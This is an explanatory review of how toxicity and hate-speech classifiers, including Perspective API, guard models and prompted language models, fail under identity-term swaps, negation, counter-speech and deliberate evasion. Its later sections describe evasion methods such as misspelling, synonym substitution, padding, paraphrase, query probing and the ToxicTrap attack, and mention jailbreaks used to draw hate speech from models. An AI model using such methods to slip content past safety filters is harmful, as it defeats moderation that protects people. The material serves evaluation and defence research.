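# Counterfactual and adversarial attacks on toxicity classifiers, and whether rationales and world knowledge defend against them

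## What does a toxicity classifier do, and what counts as an attack on it?

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores or labels text for abusive, hateful or otherwise toxic content. Newspapers use these classifiers on reader comments, social networks use them on posts, and AI developers use them on the inputs and outputs of language models. They process far more text than human moderators could read. Jigsaw (2021), the Google unit behind the best-known classifier, reported receiving 500 million requests a day.

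Toxicity classifiers miss some toxic texts and flag some harmless ones, and small changes of wording can cause either mistake. A swapped letter may get an insult past the filter, and a harmless remark that mentions a minority may be flagged. Researchers test classifiers with counterfactual edits, which are minimal changes to a text made to see whether the verdict responds as it should. As defences, they have proposed making the classifier give reasons for its verdict and supplying it with background knowledge about the world.

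### From text to score to decision

Jigsaw's program is Perspective API, a free service that receives a text from other software and returns a number. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes one version. The model converts each byte, the raw codes that stand for characters, into a list of numbers. At every position, it scores candidate groups of one to four bytes and blends them into units that work roughly like fragments of words. A transformer, the standard type of neural network for text, combines these units across the whole comment, and a final layer reduces the result to a value between 0 and 1.

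Jigsaw trained the model on examples that people had labelled, 38 million records for this version, and the score reflects the patterns that separated the toxic examples from the rest. No step uses a list of forbidden words. Conversation AI, the research initiative behind the first Perspective models, described the score as a measure of how similar a text is to comments that people had called toxic. A text can be similar to those comments without being toxic, or toxic without being similar to them.

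In Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, the sample comment scores 0.9 out of 1.0, and whoever runs the website decides what to do with it. Websites usually set a threshold, and the software treats any text that scores above it as toxic. Academic work on language models has mostly used 0.5. Unitary, which publishes an open classifier called Detoxify, suggests 0.7 as a starting point. The comment software described on the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* page defaults to 0.8. So if a model gives a comment 0.75, the comment is toxic under the first two thresholds and acceptable under the third.

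According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a Perspective score expresses the model's confidence under an artificial assumption, and it measures neither how severe a comment is nor how many people would object to it. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a test set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts, a balance found in hardly any real comment section. Perspective's documentation presents the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic, which encourages people to read 0.75 as something like "three in four readers would find this toxic".

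### Toxicity, hate speech and profanity

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hate speech is a narrower category that attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or gender. Profanity is swearing. "Your article is stupid" is toxic but isn't hate speech. "That was a damn good goal" contains profanity but is neither toxic nor hateful. A polite sentence about sending a minority "home" can be hate speech. Jigsaw's classifier, Perspective, returns separate scores for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity, but most research uses only its general toxicity score.

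Training data can blur these distinctions. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) compared how often hateful posts contained swearing in the English hate speech datasets then in use. In a 2017 Twitter dataset collected by searching for known hate terms, 69.8 per cent of the hateful posts contained an expletive. In the paper's own dataset, built to capture indirect hate, the figure was 3.2 per cent. A model trained on the older data could do well by learning to spot swear words, but it would then have little basis for detecting hateful posts without them.

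Using a toxicity score to measure something else causes a different kind of failure. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's scores matched human judgements of political incivility poorly at every possible threshold. This must be partly because the model wasn't trained to detect incivility.

People often disagree about the right label for a comment. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85 per cent of the comments. Even when they all agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult. Every experiment on attacks counts errors against a label it assumes is correct, and that assumption is safer for blatant insults than for sarcasm and insinuation.

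### Four kinds of system

The oldest systems still relevant here are fine-tuned encoders. An encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, has already learned general patterns of language from a large amount of ordinary text, and it turns a passage into a numerical summary. A researcher fine-tunes it by continuing its training on labelled comments until the summary predicts the label. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Google, reports that these models catch explicit slurs well but struggle with sarcasm and coded language. Lees and colleagues add that misspellings and emojis can break a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments, because encoders of this type split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary.

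The second group consists of commercial services, such as Perspective and OpenAI's moderation endpoint. They differ from the first group more in access than in design, because each company keeps its model on its own servers and outsiders see only the output.

A prompted language model is a general-purpose system such as GPT-4 that receives an instruction ("Is the following comment hate speech?") along with the text. It needs no training for the task. Researchers can add a few worked examples to the prompt, or use chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in text before it gives its verdict. Kath and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4, without any examples, reached an F1 (a combined measure of accuracy, explained below) above 0.75 on standard tests, about the level at which non-experts agree with each other. They also cite evidence that the same model can call an implicitly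 abusive sentence harmful under one wording of the prompt and neutral under another. A test therefore evaluates the model together with its prompt, and the result may not hold for a different prompt. The model's earlier training also affects its labels. In one comparison, Flan-T5 labelled too few texts as abusive, while Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5, which their developers had tuned on human feedback to be cautious, labelled too many.

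Guard models are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is the most prominent, and ShieldGemma is another. Llama Guard checks both what a user asks a chatbot and what the chatbot answers, and an administrator can write a new policy into the prompt without retraining the model. Large platforms tend to combine several of these systems. According to Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, they send easy cases to small, fast models and keep the large ones for ambiguous content, because running a large model on every post would cost too much. An attacker on such a platform may only have to get past the small model.

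### Edits that should and should not change the verdict

If someone changes one character in the comment "My neighbours are idiots", it might read "My neighbours are idi0ts". Any reader still sees the insult, so the correct verdict stays the same, and the edit is called label-preserving. Replacing "idiots" with "dentists" removes the insult and reverses the correct verdict, so that edit is called label-changing.

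An adversarial edit is one that someone chooses because it makes the classifier wrong while leaving the correct label unchanged. If the classifier flags "idiots" but passes "idi0ts", replacing the letter with a zero was a successful attack. Edits to harmless text can also cause errors. "My neighbours are gay dentists" is as harmless as "My neighbours are dentists", so a classifier that flags only one of them has failed, whether or not anyone intended it to.

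A robust classifier should keep its verdict when an edit preserves the correct label and reverse it when an edit changes that label. A program that flags every text would look perfectly stable on a test made up only of label-preserving edits, even though it also flags harmless texts. A program that flags nothing would be just as stable and just as useless. Much research tests only one kind of edit, usually because that kind is easier to produce in bulk. When robustness appears to improve, these tests don't show whether the classifier has become better or merely less responsive.

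Whether an edit counts as an attack depends on human judgement and can't be determined from the score alone. Suppose an edit lowers a comment's score from 0.85 to 0.4. The classifier has made an error if the writer only disguised the insult, but it has worked as it should if the writer removed it.

### Counting the failures

Suppose a test set holds 100 toxic comments and 100 harmless ones, and a classifier flags 80 of the toxic comments and 5 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of toxic texts that it flags, is 80 per cent. Its false positive rate, the share of non-toxic texts that it flags, is 5 per cent. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that are toxic, is 80 out of 85, or 94 per cent. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.86. Lowering the threshold usually raises both recall and the false positive rate, so either figure alone is of little use for judging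 a classifier.

Suppose an attacker edits the 80 toxic comments that the classifier caught, leaving the insult in each intact, and 20 get through. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts, correctly classified before the edit, that the classifier then gets wrong. Here it is 20 out of 80, or 25 per cent. Recall on the whole toxic set drops from 80 to 60 per cent. The success rate excludes the 20 toxic comments that the classifier originally missed, because they already pass without being disguised. For attacks that aim to get harmless text flagged, the calculation starts from the 95 harmless comments that the classifier correctly let through. If it flags 19 of those after editing, the rate is 20 per cent.

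Because the attack success rate leaves out toxic comments the classifier missed before the attack, it can make a weak classifier look robust. A classifier that catches only 10 of the 100 toxic comments and loses 1 of those 10 under attack has an attack success rate of 10 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the other classifier. But it lets 91 toxic comments through, while the other lets through 40. The attack success rate should therefore be reported with the classifier's recall.

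Balanced test sets also make precision look better than it will be in use. On a site with 100,000 comments, of which 1,000 are toxic, the classifier with 80 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false positive rate catches 800 toxic comments and wrongly flags 4,950 harmless ones. About six in every seven flags are wrong. A defence that stops more attacks by flagging slightly more comments of every kind can easily do more harm through wrong flags than it prevents by stopping attacks.

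How many attacks succeed depends on what the attacker knows, so results against an attacker who knows little are poor evidence of how a classifier would do against one who knows more. Someone who has the model's internals, as anyone does when the developer has published the model, can calculate which characters or words affect the score most. Someone who sees only the scores can get similar information by deleting one word at a time, resubmitting the text, and noting which deletion lowers the score most, and can then disguise that word. Someone who sees only the decisions learns whether each attempt passed but not how close it came, and so generally needs many more attempts.

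Ordinary commenters sometimes get this last kind of feedback. The Coral software warns writers whose comments score above the threshold and lets them make changes. If the new version scores below the threshold, it appears as normal. Otherwise, it goes to a moderator. Jigsaw reported in 2021 that 40 per cent of users in one trial changed their comment after such a warning. In a separate study, 44.7 per cent of those who edited their language replaced or removed offensive words. Jigsaw presents these results as successes, and many of the changes probably were, but "replaced" also covers respelling an insult so that the classifier accepts it.

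### Reasons, knowledge and the data to test them

An extractive rationale is the set of words or sentences in the input that a model selects as its evidence. For the comment about the neighbours, the rationale would be the word "idiots".

A written rationale is a person's or model's free-text explanation of why a text is or is not toxic. For the same comment, it might be "The writer insults the neighbours' intelligence."

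World knowledge means facts about people, events, stereotypes or coded terms that are not in the text but that a reader needs to see what it implies. ElSherief and colleagues give the example of a tweet in which a hate group feigns horror at Disney having to hire Americans. A reader has to know the group's views to see that the real complaint is about non-white workers.

That tweet is also a case of implicit hate, which conveys its hateful meaning without slurs or swearing, by implication, irony or stereotype. Three of the four collections of text that recur in the experiments are largely about hate of this kind:

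- Jigsaw/Civil Comments: online comments with toxicity labels from human raters, which Jigsaw used in public competitions and many classifiers have learned from.
- ToxiGen (2022): 274,000 machine-written statements about demographic groups, some toxic and some benign.
- Latent Hatred (2021): 22,584 posts, mostly from US hate groups on Twitter, with a written statement of the implied meaning for 6,346 of them.
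- Social Bias Frames, or SBIC (2020): 44,671 posts from mixed sources, with the group each one targets and the bias it implies.

None of these datasets is a neutral sample of what people write online. ElSherief and colleagues point out that 31 per cent of the posts in Social Bias Frames are questions that lead up to a mean joke, so a model could learn the form of the joke and little about prejudice. Kath and colleagues note that human raters agreed only moderately about the statements in ToxiGen.

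### Perspective API and its closure

Perspective has been the usual commercial target for tests of this kind. It launched in 2017, is free, covers 18 languages, and has helped moderators at the *New York Times* decide which comments to read first. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. In 83 of them, researchers compared other methods with it or evaluated it. In most of the others, they used it as a measuring tool, for example on online discussions (50 papers) or the output of language models (61).

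Jigsaw will end its Perspective API service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and will not directly help users move to another tool. Its stated reasons are that AI capabilities have evolved and that there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that the closure makes an existing problem permanent. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time because slurs and coded language change, but users could not request a particular version, and Jigsaw said it could not announce every update. Two researchers who sent the same sentence a year apart might have tested different models without knowing it.

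The best measurement of how much this mattered comes from Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of about 100,000 text fragments that its makers had scored with Perspective before September 2020. The number of fragments above the 0.5 threshold fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper calls this a 49 per cent reduction, but its own counts give 46. About 10,000 fragments went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Rescoring also changed results based on such scores. According to a summary of the paper published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, rescoring alone lowered GPT-3's worst-case toxicity on toxic prompts from 0.75 to 0.62.

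Part of that drift may come from the switch, between the two dates, to the byte-level model that Lees and colleagues described in 2022. The switch cannot explain all of it, because scores also changed in HELM, a public benchmark for comparing language models that was only about six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its results. The toxicity figures changed for 13 of its 37 models, which moved 24 models in the ranking, one of them from 35th place to 23rd.

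Changes to Perspective's model can make an attack look successful when it wasn't. Suppose a team takes the published score of a toxic comment, edits the comment, and sends only the edited version to Perspective. If the score has dropped below the threshold, the team will record a successful attack, even though the unedited comment might by then have passed too. Scoring both versions on the same day avoids this error but does not make the result repeatable, because the success rate was measured against the model as it stood that day, and many papers do not report the date.

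Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that some record survives. Later researchers will be able to check old scores and compare new classifiers with a fixed baseline. The scores will be much less useful for testing attacks, because a new attack requires scoring newly written texts, and Perspective will be unavailable from January.

The position paper concedes that Perspective's faults are well documented partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. There is no comparable record for closed competitors. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, an obvious replacement, uses a model name ending in "latest", and the underlying model may change as well. For new work, the paper recommends models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers, which anyone can keep and run again.

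## What happens when an identity term or a negation in the text is changed?

An early classifier built at Jigsaw gave the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments and 0.5 per cent of all comments. Since roughly one comment in ten was toxic, these figures imply that more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The same calculation for "heterosexual" gives about 6 per cent. The classifier learned to associate "gay" with toxicity, which raised the scores of harmless sentences too.

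To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues put identity terms into templates, some harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all ___"). A classifier that treats the groups alike should have the same false positive rate for every term, but theirs had different rates. To balance the training data, they then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. This reduced the total difference in false positive rate between terms by 29 per cent, while adding the same number of random passages slightly increased it. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

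The harm from such an error depends on how a website uses the score. If the site removes high-scoring comments, its users will find it hard to discuss anything that involves the word "gay". If moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones, harmless comments with that word may appear sooner than others.

### The gap between a sentence and its swapped versions

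Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, trained a similar classifier on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. It gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. "Some people are Muslim" scored 0.46 and "Some people are Christian" 0.04.

They proposed a single number for such differences, the counterfactual token fairness gap. Take a text x, replace its identity term with each of n others, and call the resulting texts x₁ to xₙ. If f is the classifier's score, then

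gap(x) = ( |f(x) − f(x₁)| + … + |f(x) − f(xₙ)| ) / n

Suppose a classifier gives "My dentist is Jewish" an invented toxicity score of 0.30. Replacing "Jewish" with "Christian" changes the score to 0.06, with "Buddhist" to 0.12 and with "Muslim" to 0.48. The absolute differences from the original are 0.24, 0.18 and 0.18, so the gap is 0.60 / 3 = 0.20. Without absolute values, the higher score for "Muslim" would cancel out the lower one for "Buddhist", making the classifier look more even-handed than it is.

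A dataset's gap is the average over all its texts that contain an identity term. Garg and colleagues measured it on short comments from a second internet forum, and their classifier's average gap was 0.14 on the non-toxic ones.

A gap of this kind does not depend on the threshold. In the invented example, all four sentences score below 0.5, so a website using that threshold would publish them all, and no user would notice the difference.

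The gap in scores between versions of a sentence also doesn't show whether the scores are right. Garg and colleagues tried replacing every identity term on a list with the same placeholder before the classifier saw the text, which guarantees a gap of zero for those terms. But the resulting classifier gave a score of 0.61 to "Some people are gay" and to the same sentence with "straight", "Jewish" or "Muslim". At a threshold of 0.5, it would flag all four harmless sentences, where the original classifier flagged one. A small gap is therefore desirable only if the false positive rate is also low.

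### When equal scores would be wrong

The gap is a valid measure only if swapping the group leaves the correct label unchanged, which isn't always true. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, but "That's so straight" is not. A joke that relies on a stereotype about one group usually stops making sense, and stops being an attack, when another group is substituted. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. In these pairs the swap changes the correct label, so a classifier that gives both versions the same score must be wrong about one of them.

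No list of words can identify these cases, so as a rule of thumb Garg and colleagues measured the gap separately for toxic and non-toxic comments and relied mainly on the non-toxic ones. Most swaps will leave a harmless comment harmless, but if a comment is toxic only because of a stereotype about the group it names, most swaps will make it harmless, and equal scores would be a mistake. One exception they give is a harmless comment about "black power", which may well become toxic when the phrase is changed to "white power".

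The rule works better for measuring classifiers than for training them. Garg and colleagues also trained classifiers with a penalty for scoring swapped versions of a comment differently. In one variant they applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments, hoping that the classifier would still distinguish between groups in toxic ones. It mostly failed to do so, and the average score gap between swapped versions of toxic comments fell from 0.241 to 0.029. This happened because the classifier's internal representations of the identity terms had become nearly interchangeable, regardless of the rest of the comment.

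With a strong penalty on all comments, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the original had caught, and it corrected the original's mistakes in only 20 cases. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83, about a third, had asymmetric counterfactuals, so even a perfect way of recognising asymmetric pairs might not recover the rest.

### Swaps written by a language model

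Replacing one word with another often produces clumsy text. A comment in the Civil Comments dataset says that headscarves are a cultural choice, since some Muslim women don't wear them. Changing only "Muslim" to "Jewish" would keep the reference to headscarves. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) instead had a language model rewrite the comment, and the model changed the headscarves to yarmulkes and the Muslim women to Jewish men.

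They started with comments that hardly any raters had called toxic and that at least 80 per cent of raters had linked to a particular group. They gave each comment to LaMDA, a Google language model, with an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims", and it returned up to 16 rewrites. Software discarded rewrites that differed too much from the original or still seemed to mention the group, and ranked the rest. Three of the researchers then rated the top-ranked rewrite for each comment. To count as good, a rewrite had to read naturally, not refer to the group, deserve the same label as the original and stay reasonably close to it in meaning.

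Deleting the words on a list gave good results only a third of the time, and fewer than half of the results read naturally. Replacing the words with listed alternatives worked surprisingly well. For comments about Islam, 84.5 per cent of these substitutions were good, compared with 62.3 per cent of LaMDA's rewrites. For comments about Judaism, transgender people and other sexual minorities, the two methods were about equal, although the researchers tried only 20 substitutions per topic.

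The case for the language model rests on the kinds of edit it can make. Word lists miss indirect references, such as a mention of headscarves. They also have trouble with characteristics that people mention only for the minority group. They change "transgender athletes" to "cisgender athletes", but hardly anyone uses that phrase except when discussing transgender athletes, so the topic stays the same. LaMDA could change the topic, for example by turning a remark that some people are born transgender into one that some people are born left-handed.

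The measured bias depended on the method used to change the text. When Fryer and colleagues scored the good pairs with Perspective, the score for comments about Islam fell by an average of 0.08 after a word-list substitution and 0.15 after a rewrite by LaMDA. The word list replaced Islamic terms with Christian ones. If Perspective scored every mention of religion somewhat higher, swapping one religion for another would hide most of that effect. Fryer and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture because their samples for comparing topics were small.

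People had to check the rewrites because mistakes distort the result in both directions. Nearly three in ten of LaMDA's rewrites of the comments about Islam still referred to it, which makes the classifier look less biased than it is. Other rewrites changed the meaning so much that the score would have moved for unrelated reasons. A language model can also add stereotypes, so the researchers asked LaMDA only to remove references to a group. All three raters were white citizens of Western countries, and they point out that this could have influenced which substitutions seemed neutral to them.

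The automatic ranking caused much of the trouble. Of the 200 comments whose top rewrite failed, 105 had a plausible one lower in the ranking. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) later used the approach on a larger scale, with 15,175 swapped posts for which a language model chose the new group itself and 21,562 for which it chose from a list.

### Negation, quotation and counter-speech

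Most identity-term swaps should leave the verdict unchanged. Adding "no" or "not" should often reverse it, and so should quoting a hateful sentence to condemn it. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests this with 3,728 short English texts in 29 functional tests, each covering one way of expressing hate or one kind of harmless text that resembles hate.

The harmless texts were written to contrast with hateful ones while changing as little as possible. For example, "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants". Both harmless and hateful texts use negation. "No Muslim deserves to die" is harmless although it mentions killing, while a sentence saying that a group's lives "do not matter" is hateful although it contains no insult. Two tests cover counter-speech, meaning replies that oppose hate. In one, the reply quotes the hateful statement. In the other, it refers to the statement,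 as in "You have to stop calling them disgusting".

To choose the tests, Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee had seen moderation systems flag people who quoted abuse to condemn it. Five trained annotators then labelled every text, and at least four agreed with the intended label in 99.4 per cent of cases. The researchers removed the rest. They had also left out humour and other types of text where people disagree about what is hateful. The labels are therefore much more reliable than those of most datasets, but the suite is easier than real moderation.

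They tested four classifiers. Two were BERT encoders, one fine-tuned on a dataset of tweets from 2017 and the other on a dataset from 2018. The other two were commercial. One was Perspective, using its score for attacks on identity with a threshold of 0.5, and the other was SiftNinja, Two Hat's moderation service. The figures are the percentage of texts that each classifier labelled correctly in December 2020 or, for SiftNinja, January 2021.

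| Type of text | Correct label | BERT (2017 data) | BERT (2018 data) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly expressed hatred of a group | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Hate expressed by negating a positive statement | hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Negated hateful statement | not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
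| Counter-speech that refers to hate | not hateful | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Neutral statement that names a group | not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Positive statement that names a group | not hateful | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| All hateful texts | hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless texts | not hateful | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

Perspective flagged almost all of the open hatred and almost all of the negated statements, so a "no" at the start of the sentence made practically no difference to its output. SiftNinja scored by far the best of the four classifiers on the negated statements because it flagged very little of anything. It also missed 97 per cent of the hate expressed through negation, so its high score does not show how well it handles negation.

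The BERT model trained on the 2017 data flagged about four in five neutral statements such as "I live with two Muslims". Dixon and colleagues had described the same error three years earlier in a less advanced kind of model. The other BERT model had the same design but got more than half of these statements right, so much of the difference must come from the training data.

HateCheck also works as an identity-swap test, because 421 of its templates appear once for each of seven groups. The first BERT model correctly classified 34.9 per cent of the texts that named women and about 69 to 74 per cent of those that named any other group. The second was least accurate on texts that named disabled people, at 37.1 per cent. Perspective's accuracy was close to 80 per cent for every group.

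Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. The texts average about nine words and come without surrounding conversation. The original suite is only in English, though *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) has extended the approach to ten languages.

### What newer systems get right

Language models handle negation better than those classifiers did, but for a while they were no better with counter-speech. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports HateCheck results for three openly available language models, averaged over prompts with different definitions of hate speech. On negated hate, Llama 3 was wrong 37 per cent of the time and Flan-T5 22 per cent, compared with at least 87 per cent for Perspective and the two BERT models. On counter-speech that quotes hate, the error rates were 94 per cent for Llama 3, 85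 for Flan-T5 and 77 for Mistral, compared with 67 to 84 for Perspective and the BERT models. This may be because a negation changes the hateful statement itself, whereas a quotation leaves it intact, so the model has to infer why the writer quoted it.

Commercial services had similar problems in 2024. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech and flagged too much counter-speech. In the worst case, Google's general text moderation service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people from ToxiGen. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185. On ToxiGen as a whole, Perspective flagged only 1.2 per cent of the harmless statements but missed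 75.4 per cent of the toxic ones.

The most recent results are much better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck in September 2026 on four prompted language models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful texts and on harmless ones, was between 95.3 and 96.6 per cent. The 2020 figures work out at 69 per cent for Perspective and 56 and 57 per cent for the BERT models. The newer models also classify counter-speech more accurately. MiniMax still had trouble with it, but got 27 of the 173 texts that quote hate speech wrong, compared with 146 for Perspective in 2020.

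This improvement may be smaller than it seems, because HateCheck has been public for years and the training data of newer models may include its texts. Wang and Song tested only models from Chinese companies and no guard models, so their results may not hold for other systems.

At this level of accuracy, scoring texts in pairs adds little. Wang and Song counted how often a model got both halves of a counterfactual pair right, and the result was always within 0.8 percentage points of what they would expect if errors in the two halves were unrelated. A model's accuracy on the original texts and on the edited ones therefore predicts its accuracy on pairs almost exactly. They found it more useful to compare the same template across groups.

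Those comparisons show that harmless texts now cause few of the problems that Dixon and colleagues described. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of the harmless texts about Black people and at most 3.6 per cent of those about any other group. But most of its errors on texts about Black people involved slurs that group members use among themselves, and HateCheck includes such texts only for some groups. On identical templates, the difference shrank to 3.6 percentage points.

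Hateful texts are now the bigger problem. In 10.5 per cent of the hateful templates, changing only the group reversed Hy4's verdict at least once, compared with 6.2 per cent for DeepSeek, 2.2 per cent for GLM and 0.9 per cent for MiniMax. Hate against women was missed most often. Hy4 missed it 8.3 percentage points more often than in the same sentences about the other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. For example, Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hateful, but not the same sentence about women.

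This pair may be asymmetric, because "women like you", said to one woman, might come from a personal quarrel. Hy4's explanation described the sentence as personal dislike of an individual. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, its explanation was that the text was personal or did not target the group, while it treated another group in the same sentence as a protected one. The asymmetry doesn't explain every miss, because Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

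A clearer instruction did not solve the problem. Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the prompt. Hy4's excess of missed hate against women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, changes small enough to be due to chance. The definition did clearly affect how Hy4 classified hate against immigrants. It mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 then missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had caught before, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list.

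## What happens when toxic text is rewritten to escape detection?

Researchers test how easily abuse can evade a classifier by editing toxic texts that it flags until it no longer flags them. Against classifiers without special training, most of these attacks succeed on more than 70 per cent of texts, and the best on more than 95 per cent. But some of the edited texts are no longer toxic, so the true success rates are lower.

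### Four kinds of edit

Character changes alter a word's spelling. Readers easily understand a misspelt insult, but a classifier trained on correctly spelt words may not recognise it.

Word substitution replaces the words that raise the toxicity score with less common ones of similar meaning. It exploits the classifier's dependence on particular words, which also causes the classifier to flag harmless text containing "gay" or "Muslim".

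Some attackers leave the abuse unchanged and add harmless text around it. This can work because the classifier gives the whole text a single toxicity score, which friendly words may lower.

In a paraphrase, a person or a language model rewrites the entire sentence. The new sentence may still be abusive but no longer contain the phrases that the classifier learned to associate with abuse.

In 2017, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues got abusive comments past Perspective simply by misspelling the offensive words or putting punctuation between their letters. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues showed in *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) that typing errors, altered word boundaries and added innocuous words could defeat the hate speech classifiers of the time. In *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022), Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan replaced words with substitutes that fitted the context,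 which reduced some classifiers' accuracy by more than 50 per cent.

### ToxicTrap

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) combines character changes and word substitution in an automated attack called ToxicTrap. The program estimates how much each word affects the classifier's output and edits the most influential words first. It stops when the classifier labels the text benign or when it has made all its permitted changes.

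The researchers, who work at Amazon, attacked three classifiers. Two were versions of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, trained on comments that Jigsaw had released. The binary version labeled each comment toxic or benign, while the multilabel version could give a comment several labels at once, such as "insult" and "threat". The third, a BERT model, classified tweets as hateful, offensive or neither.

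An attack on the multilabel classifier counts as successful only if every toxic label disappears. Let b(x) be 1 if the classifier labels text x benign and 0 otherwise, and let t(x) be 1 if it gives x the toxic label t. The attack must turn x into an edited text x′ such that

b(x) = 0, b(x′) = 1, and t(x′) = 0 for every toxic label t

An edit that removes the label "insult" but leaves "threat" counts as a failure. Even so, ToxicTrap succeeded on 98.75 per cent of the comments it attacked. Its success rate was 99.27 per cent against the binary classifier and 72.23 per cent against the tweet classifier. It averaged fewer than 50 queries per text in each case.

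The binary classifier flagged only about 60 per cent of the toxic comments in the test set before the attack, and would still have flagged less than half a per cent of them afterwards.

An attack's success rate depends on how hard the attacker tries as well as on the classifier. For tweets, a more exhaustive search with about nine times as many queries raised the rate from 72 to 90 per cent, so the lower figure does not mean that the tweet classifier was safe.

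Bespalov and colleagues then tried adversarial training, in which the classifier also learns from attacked texts with their correct labels. They trained each classifier on ToxicTrap's examples and attacked it again. The attack's success rate against the tweet classifier fell from 72.23 to 11.17 per cent. The other two classifiers became only slightly more robust by comparison. The attack still fooled the multilabel classifier on 71.7 per cent of comments and the binary one on 60.28 per cent. Performance on ordinary text hardly changed for any of the three.

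In a further test, they trained the tweet classifier on five other attacks and then tested it against ToxicTrap, which it had not encountered before. Only 6.08 per cent of the attacks succeeded, but this time ordinary performance did suffer. F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.685, and average recall across the three categories from 0.71 to 0.641.

The classifier had not been trained on ToxicTrap, but it had been trained on five similar attacks. These also misspell words or replace them with near-synonyms, and several take their synonyms from the same source. Bespalov and colleagues suggest that the attacks share underlying patterns. They did not test the classifier against paraphrases or added text, or try the broader training on the Jigsaw comments, where the defence had been weakest.

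### Hate speech written by language models

Language models can produce hateful text in bulk, and classifiers trained mostly on human writing may not recognise it. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked six language models for positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 groups. They sometimes added a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards. Three of the researchers labelled the output and found 3,641 hateful texts and 4,197 harmless ones.

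Perspective's F1 was 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 but 0.621 on text from GPT-4. Shen and colleagues conclude that classifiers are less effective on text from newer language models, but their figures suggest that much of this drop came from false alarms. Perspective correctly classified 81.5 per cent of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3 per cent of GPT-4's. Profanity appeared in 17 per cent of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and 53 per cent of GPT-4's.

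Most of the tested classifiers did worse on a set of human-written posts than on the machine-written texts. Perspective's F1 was 0.679 on the human posts and 0.821 on the machine-written texts overall. So hate speech does not seem to become harder to detect just because a language model wrote it.

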